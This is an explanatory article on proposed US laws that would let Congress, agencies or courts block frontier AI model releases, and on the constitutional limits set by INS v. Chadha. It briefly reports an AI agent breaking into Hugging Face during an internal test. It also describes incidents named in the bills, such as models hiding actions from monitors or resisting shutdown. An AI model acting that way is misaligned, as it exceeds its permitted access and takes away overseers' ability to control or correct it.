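# Legislative and agency vetoes over frontier AI model releases and their constitutional limits

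## What it means to give someone a veto over an AI model release

A veto over an AI model release is legal authority to stop a developer from making an AI model available to people outside the company. In 2025 and 2026, members of the United States Congress and at least one AI company proposed several versions of this power. Their proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Bills identify these models by the computing power or money used to train them, the developer's revenue, or what the models can do. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the proposals.

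Lawsuits and fines mostly come after an injury. Supporters of a veto think that is too late when a model might help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. A draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, pitched to lawmakers in October 2026 mentions both dangers, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. President Donald Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown. In a post quoted in WLRN's September 2026 survey of pending bills, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, he wrote that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

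The Constitution divides power among Congress, the President and the courts, and limits what each may do to a private company. So even if everyone agreed that a model was dangerous, whether the government could legally stop its release would depend on which part of the government gave the order and by what procedure. "Disapproval power" is a useful general term that covers both the power to stop a release that would otherwise go ahead and the power to withhold a permission that the release needs.

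### Training, internal use, paid access and published weights

An order could stop an AI model at several stages, the first of which is training. Over weeks or months, a developer uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to process a vast body of text, images or audio and adjust the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it responds to an input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. An order at this stage prevents every later risk, but the official who gives it has little evidence to go on, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet and even developers often find it difficult to predict which capabilities a model will acquire.

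A veto over a model's release does not stop the developer from using the model inside the company once training ends. Frontier developers increasingly use models this way to automate their own research, under limited outside oversight, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began during an internal test with a model that OpenAI had not released (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Even a strict release veto would not have covered that test.

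The scope of a veto can depend on whether the bill restricts "releasing" or "deploying" a model. In a release veto, "release" means only making the model available outside the developer, by selling access or publishing the weights. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal use, found that most legal definitions of "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, and that some expressly include internal use. A ban on "deploying" a model without approval might therefore stop the company's own engineers from using it.

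With paid access, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch for abuse, cut off a user, or withdraw the model. A veto over paid access can therefore work after release as well as before it, and officials can reverse a mistaken approval or a mistaken block. In 2026, for example, access to two Anthropic models stopped on 12 June because of US export-control restrictions and returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Withdrawing a model does not undo harm that users have already done with it, and other developers may already have trained their own models on its answers, a technique known as distillation.

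Once a developer publishes a model's weights, however, anyone can download the model, run it privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, pointed out in 2024 that developers cannot then rescind access to the weights. A distribution platform can delete its copy, but people who already have the file can still share it. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7b, through BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer network with no central server to switch off. Deleting a model from the big platforms does deter casual misusers, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges, but it does not deter determined ones.

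So a veto over published weights has to come before publication or it achieves very little. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers set the capability levels that trigger caution lower for models whose weights they mean to publish, because few controls remain afterwards. It also notes that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. A mistaken block therefore delays a release, but a mistaken permission cannot be undone.

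That asymmetry favours early review, but it does not determine how strict the review should be. Published weights let researchers inspect a model directly, hospitals and firms keep sensitive data on their own machines, and poorer countries adapt models to their languages. Blocking a release withholds these benefits and may not delay comparable models for long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so another developer, perhaps a foreign one, might soon publish a model comparable to the one the US government had blocked.

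Releases do not always fit under one heading. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. A developer might begin with a preview for a few dozen business partners and widen access month by month. It will also keep adjusting the model after launch. Anyone drafting a release veto has to decide whether the preview counts as a release and how large an update must be to count as a new one.

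### How Congress makes a federal law

Several possible vetoes over AI model releases would skip part of the procedure for making federal law. Article I, section 7 of the Constitution, reproduced in University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 7, Clauses 2 and 3*, sets two requirements. The House of Representatives and the Senate must both pass a bill in the same form (bicameralism), and Congress must then send it to the President (presentment).

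The President can sign the bill, which makes it law, or return it with objections. A returned bill becomes law only if two thirds of each chamber vote for it again. If the President does neither within ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law without a signature unless Congress has adjourned. In that case the bill dies, and Congress cannot override the veto. FindLaw's *Article I, Section 7* describes this outcome, known as a pocket veto.

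The framers wanted a second chamber because its members would answer to different constituencies and might catch what the first had missed. Legislation still needs the approval of both chambers, although the contrast between them has faded since the Seventeenth Amendment let voters elect senators, according to the legal reference site Justia.

James Madison foresaw that Congress might avoid presenting a bill to the President by calling it something else. At his urging, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Presentment Clause*, the Constitutional Convention added a clause requiring that orders, resolutions and votes that need the agreement of both chambers also go to the President. The National Constitution Center says the clause prevents Congress from sidestepping the presentment rule. A joint resolution therefore follows the same path as a bill and has the same force.

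Congress could also try to get around the Presentment Clause in a subtler way, which is the one relevant to AI. It could pass a statute, signed by the President, that lets one chamber take a further legislative step later on its own. According to the Heritage Foundation's essay, this violates the Clause even though the statute itself went through every stage of lawmaking. The Supreme Court struck down a one-chamber veto of this kind in INS v. Chadha in 1983.

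### Statutes, rules, orders and licences

Congress usually passes a statute and leaves an agency, such as the Commerce Department, to apply it to individual cases. The terms for what agencies do come from the 1946 *Administrative Procedure Act*, which is available on the National Archives website.

A rule is an agency statement with future effect that implements or interprets law or policy. A typical rule would be "Every developer must complete a security test before releasing a frontier model", which applies to a whole class of companies. An order is the final disposition of a matter other than rule making, and in practice it tends to concern a particular party, such as "This developer may not release this model." A rule can also concern a single party, because the Act's definition includes statements of "general or particular applicability". Even so, most rules on AI testing would be general,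 and most decisions to stop a release would be orders about one company.

The Act defines a licence as almost any form of official permission, including a certificate, approval or registration. Licensing includes refusing, suspending, revoking or attaching conditions to that permission, and the Act classifies licensing decisions as orders. If a developer needs an agency's approval before it can release a model, that approval is a licence, even if the sponsors of an AI bill call it "evaluation" or "certification".

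The Administrative Procedure Act excludes Congress and the courts from its definition of an agency. An agency that blocked a release would have to follow the Act's procedures, unless the statute creating the veto set different ones, but the Act would not require a House committee to follow them if it voted to block the same release. Congress can also legislate about one company or one model, though a law aimed at a single named party raises additional constitutional objections.

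### Who decides, what happens by default, and when

Disapproval powers differ in who holds them. A statute could let the House alone, the Senate alone, or a committee stop a release by resolution. Each of these would be a legislative veto, which is a statutory power that lets one or both chambers, or a committee, block or undo an action without passing a new law. None of the bills in WLRN's survey would give the decision to a single chamber or a committee. Congress could instead keep the decision and pass a law each time, with votes in both chambers and presentment to the President. It could also give the decision to an agency. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with sponsors from both parties, would do this by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development. Finally, a court could decide. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would make the request and a federal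 judge in Washington would rule on it.

The default matters as much as who holds the veto. If officials do nothing, the developer may proceed under a release-unless-blocked system but must wait under a blocked-unless-approved one. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill, is of the second type. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reports that a developer could not put an advanced system into use until it had shown compliance with an Energy Department testing programme. Some oversight schemes contain no disapproval power. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, described the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act as a system of private audits after training, with no agency veto over a model's release.

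Changing the default can change who holds the power. If no frontier model could be released until Congress approved it by joint resolution, either chamber could stop a release by declining to vote, which would have much of the practical effect of a one-chamber veto. The Senate bill requires this kind of approval for a smaller matter. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers, but according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the change would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

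The remaining choice is when an official decides, which may be before release, based on tests, or after it, based on what has happened in the world. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, takes the second approach and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown once a company had reported a serious incident. The strongest power of this kind is an emergency suspension order, which halts a model's development, release or use immediately and leaves any full hearing until afterwards. Power to act after release may be enough for models offered through paid access, but it cannot recover copies of weights that have already been published.

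### The case of Model M

Suppose a statute requires developers to notify the government 45 days before releasing a new frontier model and forbids release in the meantime. On 1 March 2027, a developer gives notice that it will release Model M on 15 April. If Congress also receives the notice, the 45 days serve as a report-and-wait period, a fixed delay during which Congress can legislate. If nobody in government acts by 15 April, the developer may release Model M under a release-unless-blocked system but not under a blocked-unless-approved system.

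The number of people who must agree to stop Model M depends on the veto's design. An agency veto might need only one official's signature, and a court-held power only one judge's, at least until an appeal. A one-chamber veto in the House would take 218 votes if all 435 members voted. The Democrats will have more than enough votes for that. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the midterm elections gave the party at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

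A new Act of Congress is much harder to get. Trump will still be President in March 2027, and if he vetoed the bill, an override with every member voting would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. On those figures, the Democrats would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. Divided government could also make a one-chamber veto tempting to a House majority that expects the President to refuse to sign its bills.

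Votes alone would not make the block lawful. Depending on who issues it, an order against Model M may have to pass up to five constitutional tests:

- Lawmaking procedure: whoever changes the developer's legal rights must either pass a law through both chambers and present it to the President, or act within authority that the Constitution or such a law already provides.
- Delegation: a statute that leaves the decision to an agency must contain an intelligible principle, meaning enough guidance to steer the agency's choice, and under the major questions doctrine it must grant powers of vast economic or political significance in clear terms.
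- Appointment and removal: the official who signs the order must hold office by a route that the Constitution permits, and Congress must not shield that official too far from dismissal by the President.
- Fair procedure: the developer must have notice and a real chance to contest the order, before it takes effect or, in an emergency, promptly afterwards.
- Free speech: if publishing or offering a model counts as speech, a block on its release may be a prior restraint, a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before publication, and courts rarely uphold those.

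## Who could block a release under the bills of 2025 and 2026

Four bills introduced in Congress in 2025 and 2026 could each keep some AI models off the market. Only the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let an official, as soon as the bill became law, block a particular model before release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let officials order a shutdown, but only after an incident. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would bar developers from releasing a model while they refused to take part in federal testing. The fourth bill, sponsored by Bernie Sanders in the Senate and Greg Casar in the House, would outlaw the most capable systems and pause other advanced development, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

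| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | House bill, July 2026 | House bill, July 2026 | Senate bill, September 2025 | Bill in both chambers, September 2026 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than $100 million of computing power, from a company earning at least $500 million a year from the technology | More than 10²⁶ training operations | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity; "advanced AI" for the pause |
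| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Congress, through the statute itself; the Energy Department runs the tests | Congress, through the statute itself; then a new cabinet-level agency |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident that has already occurred | Developer's failure to take part in testing | None: ban and pause apply automatically |
| Standard of proof | Preliminary determination, then a written finding; "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Secretary's determination, with no stated standard | None: the prohibition applies automatically | Not in the sponsors' summary |
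| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No time limit | Until the developer complies; testing programme ends after seven years | Ban permanent; pause until the agency has rules and a review process |
| Penalty | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
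| Court review | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days | No special provision | Not in the sponsors' summary |

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) began as a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published with four colleagues on 4 June 2026 (Roll Call, 2026). The draft included penalties of up to $1 million a day (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*), but Zweifel-Keegan describes it as giving no agency a veto over releases. If he is right, the sponsors added the emergency power in the seven weeks before they introduced the bill on 23 July.

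### What would have to happen first

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act on a prediction of harm. The bill defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives someone help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or that evades the control of its developer or user.

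The risk must be "imminent", but the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because "present" describes the risk rather than the disaster, almost any existing catastrophic risk would qualify. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary suspend a model because a disaster was foreseeable, without showing that it was close. A judge might reject that reading because it leaves "imminent" with almost no meaning, but the sponsors would do better to fix the definition than to leave the question to a lawsuit.

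The trigger for an emergency order also does not require the Secretary to weigh a model's benefits. Elsewhere, the bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and outside auditors must apply that test.

Those auditors are one likely source of evidence. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to retain an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. If the auditor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Smaller developers would not need one of these auditors to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The next tier down would need only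 an outside check that they followed their own safety framework, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The emergency power would still cover every frontier developer, so the Secretary might have much less evidence when using it on a smaller company.

The text of the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Homeland Security Secretary act only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a broader authority to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". If the developer of Model M plans to release it on 15 April 2027, Homeland Security could not stop the release unless the model had already caused such an incident inside the company.

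Such incidents would include ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from unintended conduct. They would also include a model concealing an action from a monitoring system or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, even if no one was injured. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that a company might first have to limit access or disable one capability, and that its own staff would carry out the order because Homeland Security would have no direct access to its servers.

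The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour. This exception could be hard to apply to cases like the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which began during an internal OpenAI test. The developer could argue that the whole episode was structured testing, and the government could reply that the test ended when the agent broke into somebody else's computers. The bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which helps the government, but it leaves "other structured testing" undefined.

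The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has the strictest default of the three bills with a published text, but it gives no official a clear power to block a release. A developer would have to join the Energy Department's testing programme and hand over whatever the department requests, which can include code, training data and weights. The programme would test the system and give the developer a report. The bill does not require a good result, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that performed badly in the tests.

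In practice, the department might still be able to delay a release because the bill sets no deadline for the tests and does not define "participate". Officials could keep asking for material and treat the developer as out of compliance until it arrived. The Energy Secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended licensing requirements, within 360 days of enactment.

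The scope of the ban in the Sanders and Casar bill depends on how the bill defines artificial superintelligence, and accounts of the definition differ. The sponsors' summary describes it as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Crowell & Moring list narrower abilities among the criteria, such as accelerating AI research, entering secured systems without authorisation and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. Because developers already use models to speed up their own research, the ban might cover existing models if any one of those abilities were enough, though it would cover far fewer if a system had to show all of them.

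Accounts also differ on what would end the pause, which affects who holds the veto. According to the sponsors' summary, it would last until the new agency had rules and a process for reviewing models, in which case the agency could end it by finishing that work. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that it would last until Congress established safety rules. If that took a new law, either chamber could prolong the pause by refusing to vote.

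### How long a block could last and who could review it

An order under the FRONTIER Act would come in two stages. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. If the danger left no time for that, the Secretary could skip the notice but would have to explain why in writing. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue the block, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with a written finding. The final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times on new findings.

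Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order against Model M on 1 April 2027. The developer has until 11 April to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 11 May, and the provisional order lapses by 16 May. A final order issued on 11 May would run until 9 August. The Secretary could appoint the hearing officer but would bear the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The bill's definitions do not include that phrase.

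The developer could not go to court on ordinary legal grounds until the Secretary had issued a final order. Only a constitutional challenge to the emergency power itself, or to the Secretary's position under the Act, could go ahead sooner. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court could review whether the evidence had justified it. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, so this could delay a release only once, for up to 45 days. Even that delay could be expensive for a company racing its competitors to market.

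After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge could set the order aside if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Filing the suit would not suspend the order.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let a developer reach a court sooner, but with less procedure beforehand. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill names no standard of review, so the judges would apply the general rules of administrative law. It also sets no expiry date for the order, so a shutdown could last until Homeland Security or a court ended it.

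Both House bills set large fines for defying an order. A company that ignored an order under the FRONTIER Act for 45 days could owe $450 million for a single continuing violation, and ignoring a Homeland Security order for the same period could lead to a $900 million fine. The FRONTIER Act also allows prison sentences for people who wilfully break an order, which may worry executives more than the fine.

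The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction issued on that ground would be unenforceable, and a developer could sue over it. An official who relied on a different ground, such as keeping technology from a foreign government, would have a good argument that this clause did not apply. A court might then have to examine the official's real reasons to decide whether it did.

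### Which models and which releases

The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill both use a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations performed in training. Agencies would have different powers to change who is covered. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could only propose a change for Congress to enact. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have to update its definitions every year and could broaden or narrow them. A court reviewing how much power Congress had delegated would find this last grant the broadest, because Homeland Security could bring in companies that Congress had left out.

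The bills also partly define what counts as a release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer does not "deploy" a model by showing it to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or test it, so a limited preview for testers would not count, but an ordinary commercial preview would. The emergency power also covers training and internal use, so the Secretary could stop a model at any stage. An order would normally cover modified versions of the model too. The ban in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill applies only to access outside the developer's custody, but the duty to take part in testing begins when a company starts a training run.

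None of these powers works well once a model's weights are public. A FRONTIER order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them, so it does not bind a stranger who has already downloaded the weights. The AI Kill Switch Act probably does not cover a company that only publishes weights, because it covers only companies that offer their technology through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill expressly treats open-source publication as a release, but its condition applies before the weights are published.

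### Drafts, outlines and a rewrite

Trahan has been revising the FRONTIER Act, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes by the end of November. The original bill would bar states from imposing their own obligations on AI developers in areas such as risk disclosure and outside audits. Trahan's version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. None of the reported changes concerns the emergency orders.

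Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, The News International reported. The bill would reportedly let the government block a release and let the developer challenge that decision in federal court. That resembles the FRONTIER Act more than Anthropic's draft, which would require the government to persuade a judge before blocking a release.

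Senator Mark Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board would give the board access to new models 45 days before release. Cruz's objection on 29 September 2026 stopped the bill. A board with only this access could warn the developer and the public about a model, but it could not block the release. To do that, it would need a separate power to refuse or suspend the release, or would have to persuade an official who had one. Warner has also proposed a SAFE AI Act, which Crowell & Moring describe as a testing and verification process led by a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

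A different SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, who published an outline on 19 November. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Unlike the FRONTIER definition, her wording describes the danger itself as immediate, but it comes from a press statement, not statutory text. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text. Their plan would let states adopt stronger protections.

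Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards exist. Crowell & Moring add that the bill would impose criminal penalties on company employees who deploy "unauthorized" systems. That offence requires someone with the power to authorise systems, so the bill would need to name that person or body.

### The part Congress would play

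None of the four bills gives the House, the Senate or a committee a veto over a model's release. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency provisions, the Commerce Secretary would send each order to the House and Senate commerce and judiciary committees within three days. The committees would also receive notice when an order ended and a report twice a year. Trahan's section-by-section summary of the rest of the bill describes no legislative veto. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Congress would get a report on each order. According to the Sanders and Casar summary, the new agency, not Congress, would set the process for reviewing models.

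The committees could not use these notices to stop a release, because they would receive them only after the Secretary's order blocking a model was in force. If the Secretary reviewed Model M and decided to do nothing, the emergency provisions would not require anyone to tell Congress. Members could hold a hearing or put pressure on the Secretary, but Congress would have to pass a law to impose or lift a block itself.

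The three full texts give Congress only one formal decision, which is whether to pass the joint resolution needed to change the Hawley and Blumenthal bill's definition of an advanced system.

### Voluntary reviews and the new Congress

While these bills were pending, the Trump administration relied on agreement with the companies. In the first days of June 2026, the President signed an executive order on pre-release reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives its title as Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order called on developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review. A developer could decline, and a voluntary review gives officials no power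 to hold back a model that worries them.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is also voluntary, so it gives no official the legal power to block a release.

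Trump has continued to oppose binding rules. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes a September post in which he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The FRONTIER Act might appeal to him slightly more than the other bills because his own Commerce Secretary would hold the power. But it would also bar the President from acting against an imminent catastrophic risk in any other way, which conflicts with the view in his post.

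Any bill in Congress that has not become law will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and by mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Congress is currently paying more attention to AI chip exports, the subject of the AI OVERWATCH Act, than to model releases.

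The Democrats will control both chambers from January. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their vote. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has already asked for the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, and the Democrats will have 56. If every senator voted, they would need four Republicans to bring a release veto to a final vote, and more to override a presidential veto. Those Republican votes would be harder to find if a rewrite lost Obernolte's support.

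## How INS v. Chadha applies to a one-chamber veto over releases

A one-chamber veto would spare the new House majority the hunt for Republican votes. Once Congress had enacted it, the House alone could stop any frontier model it thought too dangerous. None of the bills described above contains this power, but a drafter could write it in one sentence:

> No covered model may be released if either House, by resolution, disapproves within 30 days of notice.

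A court would almost certainly strike down this one-chamber veto. The controlling precedent is *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case in which the U.S. Supreme Court ended the use of one-chamber vetoes as binding law.

### The House resolution against six people

Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States on a student visa in 1966 and stayed after it expired in 1972. Immigration law let the Attorney General suspend the deportation of someone who had lived in the country for seven years, had good moral character and would suffer "extreme hardship" if deported. An immigration judge, acting for the Attorney General, found that Chadha met these conditions and suspended his deportation in June 1974.

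The Attorney General had to report every suspension to Congress. If either chamber passed a resolution against it before the end of the following session, the government had to deport the person.

Congress took no action on Chadha's case for a year and a half. On 12 December 1975, a week before its deadline, the chairman of the House immigration subcommittee, Joshua Eilberg, introduced a resolution against six people, including Chadha. He told the House that the committee had reviewed 340 cases and believed these six did not meet the statutory requirements, particularly on hardship. Other members had no printed copy of the resolution. The House passed it on 16 December without debate or a recorded vote, and did not send it to the Senate or the President.

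The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) agreed with Chadha that the veto was unconstitutional but concluded that it had no power to disregard the statute, so the House and Senate defended the law. Chadha won on 23 June 1983, seven and a half years after the House vote. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six of the nine justices, and Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result for a narrower reason. Justices Byron White and William Rehnquist dissented, though only White defended the veto.

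### Burger's test

Burger was willing to assume that legislative vetoes were useful. He quoted a count of 295 veto-type provisions that Congress had put into 196 statutes between 1932 and 1975. He thought their growing use called for closer scrutiny, because a convenient procedure can still violate the Constitution.

The U.S. Supreme Court then had to decide whether the House had legislated when it voted against Chadha. A chamber can do many things alone, such as setting its own rules, so not every vote is legislation. The Court looked at the character and effect of the vote, asking whether the House had altered "the legal rights, duties, and relations of persons" outside the legislative branch. It had, because Chadha lost his permission to stay and the Attorney General acquired a duty to deport him.

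Burger checked this conclusion against what Congress could have done without the veto provision. It could have forced Chadha's deportation only by passing a law, and Burger left open whether a law against one named person would be valid. Congress had also needed a statute to let the Attorney General grant exceptions, and overruling one of those exceptions was the same kind of policy decision. Once Congress had delegated the decision, it had to accept the results until it changed the statute.

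The Constitution lets one chamber act alone on certain matters. The House can impeach an official, and the Senate tries impeachments, confirms or rejects the President's nominees, and approves treaties. Each chamber also controls its own internal affairs. Burger thought the framers defined these exceptions so precisely because they did not want anyone to infer others.

Agencies alter people's rights every day without a vote in Congress, so lawyers for Congress asked why the Attorney General should be exempt from the lawmaking procedure when a single chamber was not. Burger replied that an official applying a statute must stay within its limits, which courts can enforce, and that Congress can withdraw the power. A one-chamber veto is not subject to these checks. An order stopping a model's release might therefore be lawful if the Commerce Secretary issued it under a statute, but void if the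 House issued it under the drafted clause.

### The clause in operation

Suppose the clause is in force when the developer of Model M gives notice on 1 March 2027, and the House passes a resolution of disapproval on 25 March. The resolution would make it illegal for the developer to release the model on 15 April, when the 45-day notice period ends and release would otherwise be legal. The House alone would thus change the legal rights of a company outside the legislative branch. None of the Constitution's exceptions covers a vote to stop a product, so the resolution would be void.

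The drafted clause is even harder to defend than the one in Chadha. There, an official first applied criteria set by Congress, and the House then overruled him. The drafted clause sets no criteria and gives no official a role, so the House would be imposing a prohibition directly on a company.

A void resolution could still delay a release. Chadha could stay in the country while his case went through the courts, but a model held back for even one year of litigation could be out of date by the end. The developer would probably ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order barring the government from enforcing the clause during the lawsuit. It would have a good chance of getting one because the clause closely resembles the one the U.S. Supreme Court struck down.

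The executive branch might also refuse to enforce the resolution. Burger noted that 11 Presidents, from Woodrow Wilson to Ronald Reagan, had at some point challenged legislative vetoes as unconstitutional. But a cautious company might not release Model M based on a President's promise not to enforce the resolution, since a later administration could enforce it.

### Variations on the clause

The veto would fail for the same reason as the one in Chadha's case even if the statute put an agency between the developer and Congress. Suppose a statute prohibits every frontier release until the Commerce Department clears the model, and lets either chamber disapprove the clearance. This is almost exactly the arrangement in Chadha's case. In both, the law starts with a general prohibition, an official lifts it for one applicant, and a single chamber reimposes it.

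The House might instead want to protect developers from an overcautious official. Congress could add a clause to the FRONTIER Act that let either chamber cancel the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders. This veto would still change legal rights and duties, because the Secretary could no longer enforce a canceled order and the developer would no longer have to obey it. Burger's test applies to resolutions that remove burdens as well as to those that impose them. In this lawsuit, though, the developer would rely on the resolution and the government would challenge it.

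A veto over general safety rules would avoid singling out one company. The federal appeals court in Washington considered a veto over a general rule in *Consumer Energy Council of America v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Wilkey, 1982). The Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978 required the energy commission to write a rule shifting part of the rising cost of gas from households to industry. Either chamber of Congress could disapprove the rule within 30 days. The commission issued it on 6 May 1980, and two weeks later the House rejected it by 369 votes to 34.

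Consumer groups sued, and the court held the veto unconstitutional because the House had changed national gas policy without the Senate or the President. Wilkey also found that the veto let a chamber of Congress take part in administering the law, which the separation of powers forbids. The result was the same even though the commission was independent, with members whom the President could remove only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Congress therefore could not save a veto over AI safety rules by having an independent AI commission write them.

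The gas case also shows how a veto can leave nobody responsible for a decision. The commission later explained that it had not judged whether its rule was good policy, because it thought Congress wanted a proposal to consider. An AI agency might likewise clear a doubtful model because it expected the House to catch any mistake, while House members assumed the agency had already resolved any doubts.

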